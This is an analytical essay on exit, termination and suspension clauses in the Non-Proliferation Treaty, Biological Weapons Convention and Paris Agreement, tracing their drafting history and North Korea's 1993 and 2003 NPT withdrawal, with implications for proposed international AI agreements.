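# Leaving a treaty before its goal is met: exit clauses in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and their use for AI agreements

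## Leaving, ending and suspending a treaty: the basic rules

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT, 1968), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC, 1972) and the Paris Agreement on climate change (2015) are among the most widely joined treaties, with about 190 parties each. A party is a state that has accepted a treaty's duties and for which the treaty is in force. Each treaty has an exit clause near the end, a short passage on how a party may leave. None has a clause on what happens once the treaty's goal has been met.

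Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight arms-control and environmental regimes, including these three, and found no criteria in any of them for ending the whole treaty. A few had a fixed term, such as the fifteen years of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Otherwise the clauses deal mainly with a state that wants to leave before the goal is met. This is puzzling because states join a treaty for its goal, yet the goal plays almost no part in the rules on how their participation ends.

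The NPT is meant to prevent any further spread of nuclear weapons and eventually to disarm the states that already have them. The BWC is meant to rid the world of biological weapons. Under the Paris Agreement, states aim to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C.

States can complete some steps towards the goals of the NPT, the BWC and the Paris Agreement, but the goals themselves require continuing effort, unlike a goal such as clearing a minefield. If no new state has acquired a nuclear weapon by 2050, the parties to the NPT still have to prevent it in 2051. Disarmament could in principle eliminate the last warhead, but people would still know how to build another, so a duty not to rebuild would have to start the same day. Under the BWC, a state that has finished destroying its stocks must still refrain from making new ones. The world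 could breach a temperature ceiling in any year, so staying below it is also a continuing task. A clause that ended the NPT once no more states were seeking the bomb would therefore end the treaty while it was working.

That only partly explains the silence, because an agreement on AI might have a goal that states can complete. Finke imagines a cap on the computing power that developers may use to train an AI system, which the parties would raise in steps as the risks came under control. In *Terminating Treaties*, a survey of exit rules, the legal scholar Helfer observes that a treaty may end in practice once the parties have performed all its obligations, and that some treaties name an event that will end them. Drafters could therefore write a clause that ends an AI agreement when its goal is met, if they could agree on how to recognise that.

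### One lake, five situations

Suppose five states around a lake agree not to catch trout for twenty years so that the stock can recover. The agreement lets any of them leave on a year's notice.

In year six, state A sends a notice of withdrawal, which many treaties call denunciation, to the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty and receives formal messages about it. A must still meet all its treaty duties during the one-year notice period, so it waits until the year ends before it starts fishing. The treaty stays in force among the other four states. If the treaty had only two parties, A's withdrawal would have ended it.

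Suppose instead that in year nine all five decide the plan was a mistake and scrap it. That is termination, which ends the treaty itself. If they lift the ban for one season because of a hard winter, they have suspended the treaty, but it still exists. Under the general law, they must avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption, so none of them may drain the spawning grounds that season.

If none of this happens, the treaty terminates by expiry when its twenty years run out, whether or not the trout have come back.

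State B, meanwhile, has been fishing at night since year three. This violates the treaty but does not end it. B is still a party, must still meet its obligations, and bears any liability the night fishing has created.

The difference between leaving a treaty through its exit clause and violating it matters a good deal in arms control. Ahlström argues in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* that a state that uses an exit clause keeps its word, because the clause was part of the bargain. Ahlström compares two cases. The United States left its treaty with Russia on missile defences in 2002 because its plans would have violated that treaty. North Korea used much the same wording to invoke the NPT's exit clause, but it had already violated the NPT.

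### Leaving by the text or by consent: Articles 54 and 56

Treaties rarely set all the rules for leaving, ending or suspending them. The background rules come from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force on 27 January 1980. It does not cover treaties that states made earlier, so its rules apply to the NPT and the BWC only where they are also customary law, meaning general practice that states accept as binding. Lawyers broadly agree that the rules on breach and changed circumstances are customary law, but Helfer calls this an open question for the rules on withdrawal.

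Under Article 54 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party may leave a treaty, or the parties may end it, either as the treaty provides or at any time if every party consents. Helfer sorts exit clauses into five types: those that allow exit at any time, only after an initial lock-in period, at fixed intervals, or on a particular occasion, and those under which a state exits automatically when it joins a later agreement. A state that ignores the treaty's exit conditions remains a party and may be in breach if it stops performing. Under Article 44, withdrawal covers the whole treaty unless the text or the parties allow otherwise, so a state normally cannot keep a treaty's benefits and drop its inspections. Article 68 lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect.

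Termination by consent requires every party to agree because it takes away all the rights of all the parties, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the text and commentary from which governments negotiated the Convention. The Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, also considered whether states that had adopted a treaty's text but not yet joined should have a say for some years, through a two-thirds vote. It dropped the idea as an undesirable complication. For a treaty with 190 parties, the rule makes termination by consent close to impossible, because a single party can block it.

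Under Article 55, a multilateral treaty stays in force even if departures leave it with fewer parties than it needed to enter into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Convention on the Political Rights of Women, for example, ends if denunciations leave fewer than six parties.

Under Article 56, a state may not leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the parties evidently meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. In either case, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. The vague word "nature" was a compromise. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the Commission on the subject in 1963, proposed lists of treaties that states could and could not leave, with alliances and trade treaties on the first list and disarmament treaties on the second. The lists divided the Commission, and the final text leaves them out.

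Senegal and North Korea have both tested the rule. At a conference in Geneva in 1958, delegates voted 32 to 12 against adding a denunciation clause to the conventions that codified the law of the sea, and 25 to 6 against adding one to a separate fishing convention. Senegal nonetheless announced in 1971 that it was leaving two of these conventions. The United Kingdom replied that they could not be denounced unilaterally and that it did not accept Senegal's step as valid. North Korea received a similar answer in 1997, when it tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human-rights treaty without an exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw. The Secretary-General reached the same conclusion under Article 54, because the other parties had not consented. In 2000 North Korea submitted an overdue report under the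 covenant, which suggests that it had accepted that it could not withdraw.

Because the NPT, the BWC and the Paris Agreement all have exit clauses, Article 56 does not govern withdrawal from them. It would govern withdrawal from an AI agreement without an exit clause, so omitting the clause would affect whether and how parties could leave.

### When another party cheats: Article 60

A breach by one party gives the others only limited rights to end or suspend a treaty. The breach must be material, meaning an unlawful repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured state may then invoke the breach as a ground for terminating or suspending the treaty. In a treaty with many parties, the others need unanimous agreement to terminate it, whether for everyone or only between themselves and the offender. A state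 especially affected by the breach may act alone, but only to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

This would be nearly useless for arms control. If the lake treaty's trout ban were a ban on warships and B secretly built a fleet, A could not rearm against B alone, because A's new ships would also break its promise to the other three. The International Law Commission recognised this problem and gave disarmament treaties as the example. Article 60 therefore also provides that when one party's material breach radically changes the position of every party, any of them may suspend the treaty with respect to itself without asking the rest. Even then, A could only suspend the treaty and would remain a party.

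The Commission was wary of going further because it had noticed that states often alleged a violation mainly as a pretext for leaving a treaty they disliked for other reasons. Even a serious breach does not end a treaty by itself. Under Article 45, a state that learns of a breach but carries on as though the treaty were still in force may lose the right to invoke that breach.

### Changed circumstances: why Article 62 rarely succeeds

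Article 62 looks like the natural refuge for a state that joined a treaty in one world and finds itself in another. Its wording is negative. A party may *not* invoke a fundamental change of circumstances unless it meets every one of these conditions:

- the parties did not foresee the change;
- the circumstances that changed were an essential basis of the parties' consent;
- the effect is to transform radically the extent of the duties still to come.

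Even then, the plea fails if the treaty fixes a boundary, or if the pleading state caused the change by breaching an obligation to another party.

If the price of trout triples, State A loses far more by keeping the ban, but its obligation not to fish is unchanged. Most complaints about changed circumstances are likewise about an obligation becoming more expensive to keep, not about a change in what it requires.

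The drafters intended this. According to the Commission's commentary, international circumstances are always changing, and any state can easily claim that the changes have made a treaty inapplicable. National courts had often recognised the principle but had always declined to apply it in the case before them. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 834th meeting* (1966) shows that one member wanted the text to make plain that a "mere" change would not be enough, and objected that it did not provide for adjudication. Governments later added a procedure, but it is slow. Under Articles 65 and 66, a state that relies on one of the Convention's own grounds must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally wait at least three months. If any party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement, and after a further twelve months either may start conciliation.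 Only disputes about peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty may override, can go to the International Court of Justice on one side's application.

The best-known test is the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), a dispute over a 1977 treaty to build dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing grave risks to its environment and to Budapest's water supply, and gave notice on 19 May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty. Czechoslovakia built an alternative on its own territory and put it into operation that October. The Court rejected Hungary's arguments based on impossibility of performance, changed circumstances and breach, and held that the notice had not ended the treaty. According to a summary by Casebriefs, a website for law students, the Court reasoned that political and economic conditions in 1977 were not so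 closely tied to the treaty's purpose as to be an essential basis of consent, and that a plea of changed circumstances can succeed only in exceptional cases. Hungary could not rely on Czechoslovakia's breach because the act the Court found unlawful, putting the alternative into operation, came five months after the notice. The Court found that both states had breached their obligations, that the treaty was still in force, and that each owed the other compensation.

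Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI agreement if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. This looks doubtful given the article's wording. Anyone drafting such an agreement would have that danger in mind, so the parties could hardly claim not to have foreseen it, and the duty to stay under a computing limit would be unchanged. A state that wants this protection needs an exit clause. Under the clauses common in arms control, the leaving state generally judges for itself whether events justify its departure. This is a much easier way out, so a state with such a clause has little reason to plead Article 62.

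### What a state still owes after it has left: Articles 43 and 70

Under Article 70, withdrawal releases the state from further performance from the date it takes effect, but leaves intact the rights, obligations and legal situations that the treaty had already created. State A may fish once its year is up, but it remains liable for any fishing it did during the notice period. Helfer regards this as a limit on opportunism, since a state cannot announce its exit and break the rule the next day. When Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights kept jurisdiction over what the state had done before the denunciation took effect.

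Article 43 adds that a state that leaves a treaty still has any duties that bind it independently of the treaty. If customary law forbids poisoning shared waters, A may not poison the lake even after leaving the trout treaty.

Neither article covers the technology, money or training that a state may have gained as a party and can keep when it leaves. During the drafting, some governments raised a similar problem, asking what should happen when one side has already benefited from a treaty before the ground for ending it arises. The International Law Commission acknowledged that questions of fairness could arise but doubted that a general rule was advisable. The matter is therefore left to the negotiators of each treaty, who can include residual duties, obligations that still bind a state after it has left. Many bilateral investment treaties, for example, protect existing investments for ten,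 fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends.

### The evidence on exit clauses

Treaty texts and negotiating records show what drafters allowed and sometimes what they rejected, such as the two-thirds vote. They are poor evidence of how an exit clause will work when a state leaves with the goal unmet. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, notes that few treaties require a leaving state to explain itself and that those requirements are easily satisfied, which the treaty texts alone do not show.

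There are very few case histories of these clauses in use. According to Finke, one state has invoked the NPT's clause, one has invoked the Paris Agreement's, and none the BWC's. States also tend to leave for several reasons at once, and there may be no public record of a government that considered leaving but decided against it.

Datasets and game theory offer more breadth. Helfer's count covers 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. That is enough to show how common exit is, but such a count gives a customs convention the same weight as the NPT. Game-theoretic models can isolate a single mechanism, such as how an easy exit affects a state's willingness to join, but they rely on assumptions about what states want.

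Draft AI agreements are evidence of what their drafters think is worth borrowing from older treaties. Finke describes efforts towards a real agreement as "still in very early stages", so the drafts have no record of states complying with them or leaving them.

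## What the three clauses say and why they were written that way

American, British and Soviet negotiators settled most of the wording of the NPT's exit clause in Moscow in July 1963, for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Drafters have since copied it into the NPT, the BWC and at least half a dozen other arms-control agreements. The Paris Agreement's clause comes from the environmental treaties of the 1980s and 1990s. It lets a country leave without giving a reason but requires a much longer wait.

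### The NPT and BWC clauses, phrase by phrase

The exit clause of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* is the first paragraph of Article X in the official text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Each party may leave, "in exercising its national sovereignty", if it concludes that certain events "have jeopardized" its supreme interests. These must be "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty". The leaving state must give three months' notice to all other parties and the United Nations Security Council, and the notice must include a statement of those events.

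The wording lets the leaving state decide for itself whether the condition is met, and no court or international body has to approve. According to *Controversies*, a chapter of an online course from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (EUNPDC), the only limit on the state's justification is a duty of good faith, which has no clear definition.

"Extraordinary" and "supreme" set a high standard, but the state that wants to leave applies it. An outsider can more easily check whether the events relate to the treaty's subject, as a neighbour's bomb programme plainly does and a dispute over fishing rights does not. The wording "have jeopardized" means that the events must already have put the state's interests at risk, but they need not involve a violation by anyone or come as a surprise. EUNPDC likens the requirement to the rule on changed circumstances in Article 62 of the Vienna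 Convention on the Law of Treaties. The two are only loosely alike, because Article 62 excludes any change that the parties foresaw, whereas the Americans wanted an exit clause in 1963 largely because they foresaw a Chinese nuclear test.

Lawyers and governments disagree about how much a state's stated reasons for leaving the NPT matter. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who negotiated the treaty for the United States and the Soviet Union respectively, argue in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005) that the right to leave is qualified. A state, they argue, has to send its reasons to the Security Council so that the Council and the other parties can judge whether they are adequate. They object that the United States told a 2005 conference of the parties that withdrawal was a "sovereign right", apparently for any reason, which was not its position when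 it negotiated the treaty. Some legal scholars go further than the United States did. EUNPDC reports that they treat the conditions in Article X as a recommended procedure, so a state could ignore them and still leave.

The wording does not fully support either side. The treaty uses "shall" for the notice and the statement, so these are more than recommendations. But the state only has to list events that it "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests", and the treaty sets no penalty for a poor list. The Security Council's power to block an exit would come from the United Nations Charter, which allows it to act against threats to the peace. Bunn and Timerbaev accept that such a threat would presumably be the test. The Council's power to stop a state from leaving would then depend on whether the departure threatened the peace, however good or bad the state's reasons were.

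Article X imposes no duties that continue after withdrawal. A leaving state need not show that it has kept the treaty, admit inspectors before it goes, or hand back equipment. The treaty does require safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But under Article III, safeguards exist for "verification of the fulfilment of its obligations" under the treaty, which suggests that they lapse when a state's obligations do. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that goods supplied under the treaty should remain under safeguards after the buyer leaves, because Article III also forbids parties to export nuclear material and equipment to non-nuclear states except on that condition. The European Union took the same view before the 2005 conference, which ended without substantive agreement. The Vienna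 Group of Ten, a group of states, later made a similar proposal, but EUNPDC describes all efforts to reform the clause so far as unsuccessful.

Adding such duties to Article X would require an amendment, and Article VIII makes amendments very difficult. A majority of all the parties must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Even then, the change applies only to states that ratify it, so a government considering withdrawal could stay under the old clause by not ratifying.

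Article XIII of the BWC repeats the NPT clause almost word for word, with the same three months' notice, the same recipients and the same statement of events. It differs on duration. The summary in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* describes the convention as "of unlimited duration", with a conference every five years to review how it operates. Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. This is consistent with a right to leave on three months' notice only if "never" means for as long as the state remains a party.

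### Paris: no reason, but a long wait

The Paris Agreement was adopted under a parent treaty, the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) of 1992. Under Article 28 of the agreement, a party may give written notice of withdrawal to the depositary, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, at any time after the agreement has been in force for that party for three years. Withdrawal takes effect one year after the depositary receives the notice, or on a later date if the state chooses one. The state does not have to give reasons, and the Security Council has no role in the procedure.

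The three-year lock-in runs separately for each state, so late joiners have to wait as long as the founders did. Finke obscures this by counting the three years from the agreement's own entry into force. Under the agreement's wording, a state that joins now becomes a party thirty days later and may give notice three years after that, and its withdrawal takes effect a year after the notice. A state that leaves and rejoins would seem to begin a new lock-in, since the agreement enters into force for it again. The NPT has no such delay, so a state could in principle give notice the day after joining.

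Article 28 also contains a quicker way out. A party that withdraws from the UNFCCC counts as having withdrawn from the Paris Agreement too. The UNFCCC has its own three-year lock-in and one-year notice period, but most states joined it in the 1990s, so their lock-in expired long ago. A state still locked into the Paris Agreement could therefore leave both treaties by giving a year's notice under the UNFCCC. It would also lose its place in the wider climate negotiations.

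Article 27 of the Paris Agreement forbids reservations, statements that exempt a joining state from part of a treaty. A government that objects to one duty must therefore accept it or stay out of the agreement.

### Six clauses compared

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), or nuclear ban treaty, keeps the supreme-interests wording but makes leaving harder. As Finke notes, its Article 17 lengthens the notice period to twelve months and prevents a state that is party to an armed conflict from leaving until the conflict is over. The wartime rule blocks withdrawal when a government is most likely to want a forbidden weapon. According to EUNPDC, the NPT's negotiators meant the outbreak of war to be one of the situations in which a state could withdraw. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the ban treaty, so there is no evidence that such a state would accept the stricter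 rule.

Article XVI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) follows the NPT formula, with ninety days' notice, and adds a paragraph on residual duties. This paragraph says that withdrawal does not affect a state's duties under other rules of international law, and it names the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would lead to the same result, so the paragraph mainly stops a leaving state from arguing that withdrawal ends those duties. Article XVI also adds the convention's Executive Council, a standing body supported by technical staff, to the list of recipients so that it learns of the withdrawal directly.

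The ozone treaties are the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and its 1987 Montreal Protocol. Finke describes their exit terms as the same as the Paris Agreement's, except that the lock-in lasts four years instead of three. No state has left either treaty.

In the table, "none added" means that the exit clause itself creates no duties that continue after a state leaves. Under general international law, a state that leaves is still responsible for what it did while it was a party.

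| Clause | Ground for leaving | Who judges it | Lock-in period | Notice period | Who receives notice | Reasons required | Residual duties | Duration | What the other parties may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article X | Extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, that have jeopardized supreme interests | The leaving state | None | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | Yes | None added | 25 years at first; indefinite since 1995 | No vote or veto; may ask the Security Council to act |
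| BWC, Article XIII | As in the NPT | The leaving state | None | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | Yes | None added | Unlimited | As in the NPT |
| Paris Agreement, Article 28 | None needed | Nobody | 3 years | 1 year, or longer if the state chooses | Depositary | No | None added | No term stated | No role in the clause |
| Nuclear ban treaty, Article 17 | As in the NPT | The leaving state | None | 12 months, and longer during an armed conflict | Depositary | Yes | All treaty duties continue until the state is out of the conflict | Unlimited | No role in the clause |
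| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article XVI | As in the NPT | The leaving state | None | 90 days | All parties, Executive Council, depositary and Security Council | Yes | Duties under other international law, including the 1925 Geneva Protocol | Unlimited | As in the NPT |
| Ozone convention, Article 19 | None needed | Nobody | 4 years | 1 year, or longer if the state chooses | Depositary | No | None added | No term stated | No role in the clause |

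### Moscow, July 1963: a formula that named nobody

The supreme-interests clause began as a compromise over how to deal with China without mentioning it. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which later became the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Their draft contained a detailed exit clause. As Bunn and Timerbaev recount, a party could leave if another party failed to meet its obligations, or if a state outside the treaty set off nuclear explosions that might endanger the party's security. A party that wanted to leave could also request a conference of all the parties to "assess the significance of the situation".

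The American negotiators needed an exit clause because the Senate had to consent to the treaty. Nobody expected China to join, and some senators might insist that the United States be free to resume atmospheric tests if China began testing.

The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, did not want an exit clause. He argued that sovereignty already allowed a state to leave any treaty when its supreme interests were at stake, so the text did not need to mention it. To help the Americans with Congress, he offered a general clause about "extraordinary circumstances". The Office of the Historian's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, a secret 1963 cable from the American delegation, describes the argument that followed.

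Averell Harriman, the chief American negotiator, objected that "extraordinary circumstances" might be almost anything, and wanted the clause to refer to a nuclear explosion in one of the forbidden environments. He also wanted a time limit, so that no state could cite an explosion from the distant past to justify leaving. If the Soviets accepted, the United States would reluctantly drop an article on peaceful nuclear explosions. Gromyko answered that the American wording implied that some unnamed state might violate the treaty. Harriman hinted that the talks might break down over this. Lord Hailsham, negotiating for Britain, asked whether the Soviets would object to any wording that tied the circumstances to a nuclear event, even if it implied no violation. Gromyko replied, "Yes, indeed!" He preferred broader language that would cover explosions without mentioning them, since everyone in the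 room would understand what it meant.

The final wording, "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty", gave the Americans their link to nuclear testing and gave Gromyko a clause with no accusation in it. Bunn and Timerbaev add that he especially wanted to avoid hinting to China that the negotiators had its future actions in mind. The negotiators dropped the list of grounds, the time limit and the conference of the parties. The negotiators who first wrote the words chose them because they were vague, though critics now treat the vagueness of the NPT clause as a weakness.

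The Americans seem to have cared much less about the length of the notice period. At the 19 July session, Harriman mentioned nine months and said the period could be longer or shorter if the Soviets wished. The final treaty set it at three months. The Americans had wanted the clause in case China tested a nuclear weapon. China carried out its first test, above ground, in October 1964, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

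The 1963 clause was written for nuclear powers that wanted to be able to resume testing if a state outside the treaty started to catch up. The NPT gave much the same exit to states that had no nuclear weapons and were promising never to acquire them. For one of those states, leaving could be a step towards a first bomb. The negotiators in Moscow did not have that danger in mind when they chose the ground for withdrawal and the three months' notice.

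### Why the NPT's drafters brought in the Security Council

When the American and Soviet delegations adapted the formula for the NPT, they added the notice to the Security Council and the statement of reasons. Bunn and Timerbaev contradict themselves on whether the 1963 treaty already required reasons. Its text does not, so their later statement that the NPT introduced the requirement is correct.

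Other delegations questioned the change at the disarmament committee in Geneva. Brazil said in February 1968 that the Charter had given the Council functions related to world peace, not to "participating in the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". Romania raised a similar question. The American delegate replied that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace and security. The Soviet delegate added on 12 March that the other parties should hear the reasons from the leaving state itself, not from another source, and that a direct statement would help the Council do its work.

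Bunn and Timerbaev conclude that the drafters wanted to inhibit withdrawals. Both men were in a position to know, but they were writing after North Korea's exit and urging the Security Council to respond to it. The 1968 replies they quote support a more modest purpose, which was to give the Council early information and three months to consult and negotiate. The drafters did not give it a vote on whether a state could leave. Under the UN Charter, the Council needs nine votes to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Those members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, so each could block action over its own withdrawal or a friendly state's.

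The evidence that other governments saw the clause as a real restraint is also weaker than it looks. Bunn and Timerbaev cite Egypt as an example of general support for the American and Soviet draft. Egypt argued that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power" and should depend on a violation, or on a third state supplying nuclear weapons to another. But the speech dates from March 1966, about two years before the debate on that draft, and the treaty did not adopt Egypt's idea. Its final wording, "if it decides", leaves the state the discretion Egypt objected to. Brazil wanted a longer list of grounds to make leaving easier, but found little support.

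Requiring a state to explain its withdrawal has had little effect so far. Ahlström judged that the requirement did not moderate the conduct of North Korea, or of the United States when it left its missile-defence treaty with Russia, and that neither state's arguments were persuasive.

### Twenty-five years, then indefinitely

Unlike the test ban of 1963, the NPT did not at first have unlimited duration. Under Article X.2, the parties were to hold a conference twenty-five years after the treaty entered into force to decide whether it should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods". The usual account is that Italy, West Germany and other states without nuclear weapons were unwilling to renounce them for ever while five states kept theirs, and that the conference was the compromise. The treaty gives no reason for the choice of twenty-five years.

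The conference could not end the treaty immediately, although choosing a single fixed period would have ended it later. The drafters also set no test for the conference's decision. Article VIII provides for a review after five years, and for further reviews at five-year intervals if a majority asks for them, to check that the treaty's purposes "are being realised". No clause links the decision on extension to the result of such a review, so the parties could extend the treaty for any reason, including its success or failure.

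Article X.2 also departs from the general rule that all parties must consent to a change in how long a treaty lasts. It let a majority of the parties make the treaty permanent for everyone. A state that disagreed could leave only under Article X.1, where it would have to cite extraordinary events, and losing the vote would be very unlikely to count as one.

The conference met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995, and on 11 May it decided that the treaty should continue in force indefinitely. Disarmament was unfinished, since the United States and Russia still had thousands of warheads each. The decision, in the copy on America's Best History, a popular history website, refers to "the complete elimination of nuclear weapons" as an ultimate goal still to be attained. The parties adopted the decision without a vote, as part of a package that also included a stronger review process, a set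 of principles on non-proliferation and disarmament, and a resolution on the Middle East.

The states without nuclear weapons could make this trade only once. Until 1995, they could have offered a short extension of the treaty and asked for progress on disarmament before agreeing to another. Article X.2 provides for only one extension conference, so they can no longer bargain this way. A government unhappy with the pace of disarmament can press its case at a review conference or leave the treaty.

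### How the BWC and the Paris Agreement got their clauses

In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the BWC to an enlarged version of the Geneva committee that had debated the NPT. The final convention uses the NPT's exit clause, which requires a withdrawing state to notify the Security Council and give its reasons, but its duration is unlimited, like that of the 1963 treaty. The BWC probably left out the NPT's conference after twenty-five years to decide on extension because every party gives up the same weapons, so nobody had to worry about making an unequal bargain permanent.

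The Biological Weapons Convention kept the three-month notice period of the Partial Test Ban Treaty, although biological weapons pose a different problem from nuclear tests. The convention gave parties nine months after its entry into force to destroy their stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes, three times as long as the notice required to leave.

The exit terms of the Paris Agreement also clearly come from earlier treaties. The ozone convention of 1985 had a four-year lock-in and a one-year notice period. The UNFCCC of 1992 shortened the lock-in to three years and kept the notice period. The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, repeated those terms in Article 27. Article 28 of the Paris Agreement has the same three paragraphs, with "Agreement" in place of "Protocol". The texts include no explanation for the change from four years to three.

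The two arms-control treaties have shorter notice periods than the Paris Agreement, probably because governments accept a slow exit only where they do not fear for their security. If the main purpose of notice were to give other states time to react, the arms-control treaties should have the longer periods, because a state that leaves one of them may be able to build a forbidden weapon quickly, while one country's emissions in a single year make little difference to the climate.

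The climate negotiators also had a chance to define success. Before the Kyoto conference, the European Union and an alliance of small island states each proposed that the protocol's objective include limiting warming to 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The islands also wanted to limit sea-level rise to 20 centimetres. The chairman, Raúl Estrada, left every such target out of his draft, partly because he feared that arguing over them would use up negotiating time. The Paris Agreement adopted a temperature goal in 2015, but its drafters reused the old exit clause and did not connect it to that goal.

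### No criteria for ending a treaty

Finke found that no treaty he examined sets criteria for its own end, but his sample was small. Besides the NPT, the BWC and the Paris Agreement, it included the nuclear ban treaty, the ozone treaties, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He chose them because they deal with large risks that resemble those of AI. The clauses in the table do support his finding. Many of the "termination conditions" in his appendix are terms for a single state's withdrawal.

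Article X.2 of the NPT comes closest to an exception, because it left the treaty's future to a collective decision, though it set no criteria for that decision. The preamble suggests that the drafters did not say what would happen once the goal was met partly because they expected another treaty to achieve it. It refers to the elimination of nuclear weapons "pursuant to a Treaty on general and complete disarmament". The negotiators of that treaty could then decide what should become of the NPT.

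Finke's appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but Article X.1 provides for three. He may have carried the figure over from START, to which he compares the NPT and for which he also gives six months. The mistake matters for anyone who uses the appendix as a guide to precedent, because it makes the four months' notice he recommends for an AI agreement look shorter than the NPT's when it is longer.

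## The Non-Proliferation Treaty clause in use: North Korea and Iran

North Korea is the only state to have used the NPT's exit clause. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving and did not need to give another three months' notice. Iranian politicians repeatedly called for withdrawal during 2026, but by late November Iran had not given notice.

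### A refused inspection and the notice of March 1993

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. According to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003), it joined grudgingly, because the Soviet Union had made membership a condition of help with nuclear research. North Korea then took more than five years to sign the safeguards agreement the treaty requires, and inspections began only in May 1992.

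The inspectors soon found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium and nuclear waste did not match the IAEA's own analysis. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002; DPRK stands for the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, North Korea's official name) explains that the mismatch suggested undeclared plutonium. The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to store waste, and North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, invoked the safeguards agreement's special inspection procedure, which can take inspectors beyond the sites a state has declared. North Korea refused again, and on 12 March it gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

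The first reason North Korea gave was Team Spirit, a military exercise that the United States held with South Korea. The second was its claim that the inspectors were biased and that the demand for a special inspection rested on intelligence "fabricated by the United States" (Bunn and Rhinelander, *NPT Withdrawal*).

Bunn and Timerbaev reject both of North Korea's reasons for withdrawing. They point out that such exercises had taken place many times and involved no nuclear weapons, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also argue that the inspectors' bias, even if real, had nothing to do with the treaty's subject. That goes too far, since the treaty relies on inspections. A better objection is that North Korea had agreed to the special-inspection procedure only a year earlier, so a request for a special inspection was hardly an extraordinary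 event.

Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the treaty's three depositaries, objected publicly on 1 April. In a statement attached to Batsanov, Weston and Ledogar (1993), *Letter dated 2 April 1993 addressed to the Secretary-General*, they questioned whether North Korea's reasons were "extraordinary events relating to the subject matter of the Treaty". They asked North Korea to retract its withdrawal notice and other parties to support the request, but did not declare the notice invalid.

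On the same day, the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and referred the matter to the Security Council. Most of the Council seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and make no nuclear weapons, according to Bunn and Rhinelander, but China would not agree. On 11 May the Council only called on North Korea to comply. A history of the IAEA on a United Nations website records 13 votes in favour and none against, with China and Pakistan abstaining.

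North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect, during direct talks with the United States. Its notice of withdrawal had led to these talks, which the treaty could not have provided.

### Ten years with one day left

For the next decade North Korea claimed to be neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it. It let inspectors maintain cameras and seals, for what it called "continuity of safeguards", but refused full inspections. Blix reported in December 1993 that this limited monitoring no longer gave any meaningful assurance that the declared sites were peaceful. In a paper on the IAEA website, North Korea claims a "unique status" under the NPT and quotes an American official, Thomas Hubbard, as saying that the United States understood this status. The quotation comes from North Korea, so it is weak evidence of the American legal position, but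 it fits with Washington's approach of negotiating without addressing the legal question.

In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that stopped inspectors from working out the reactor's history. In June it left the IAEA, but it remained a party to the NPT and, in the agency's view, was still bound by its safeguards agreement. A visit by former American president Jimmy Carter that month calmed the crisis. Bunn suggests in both of his joint articles that Carter's visit led North Korea to suspend its withdrawal from the NPT, but the IAEA's chronology puts the visit a year after the suspension.

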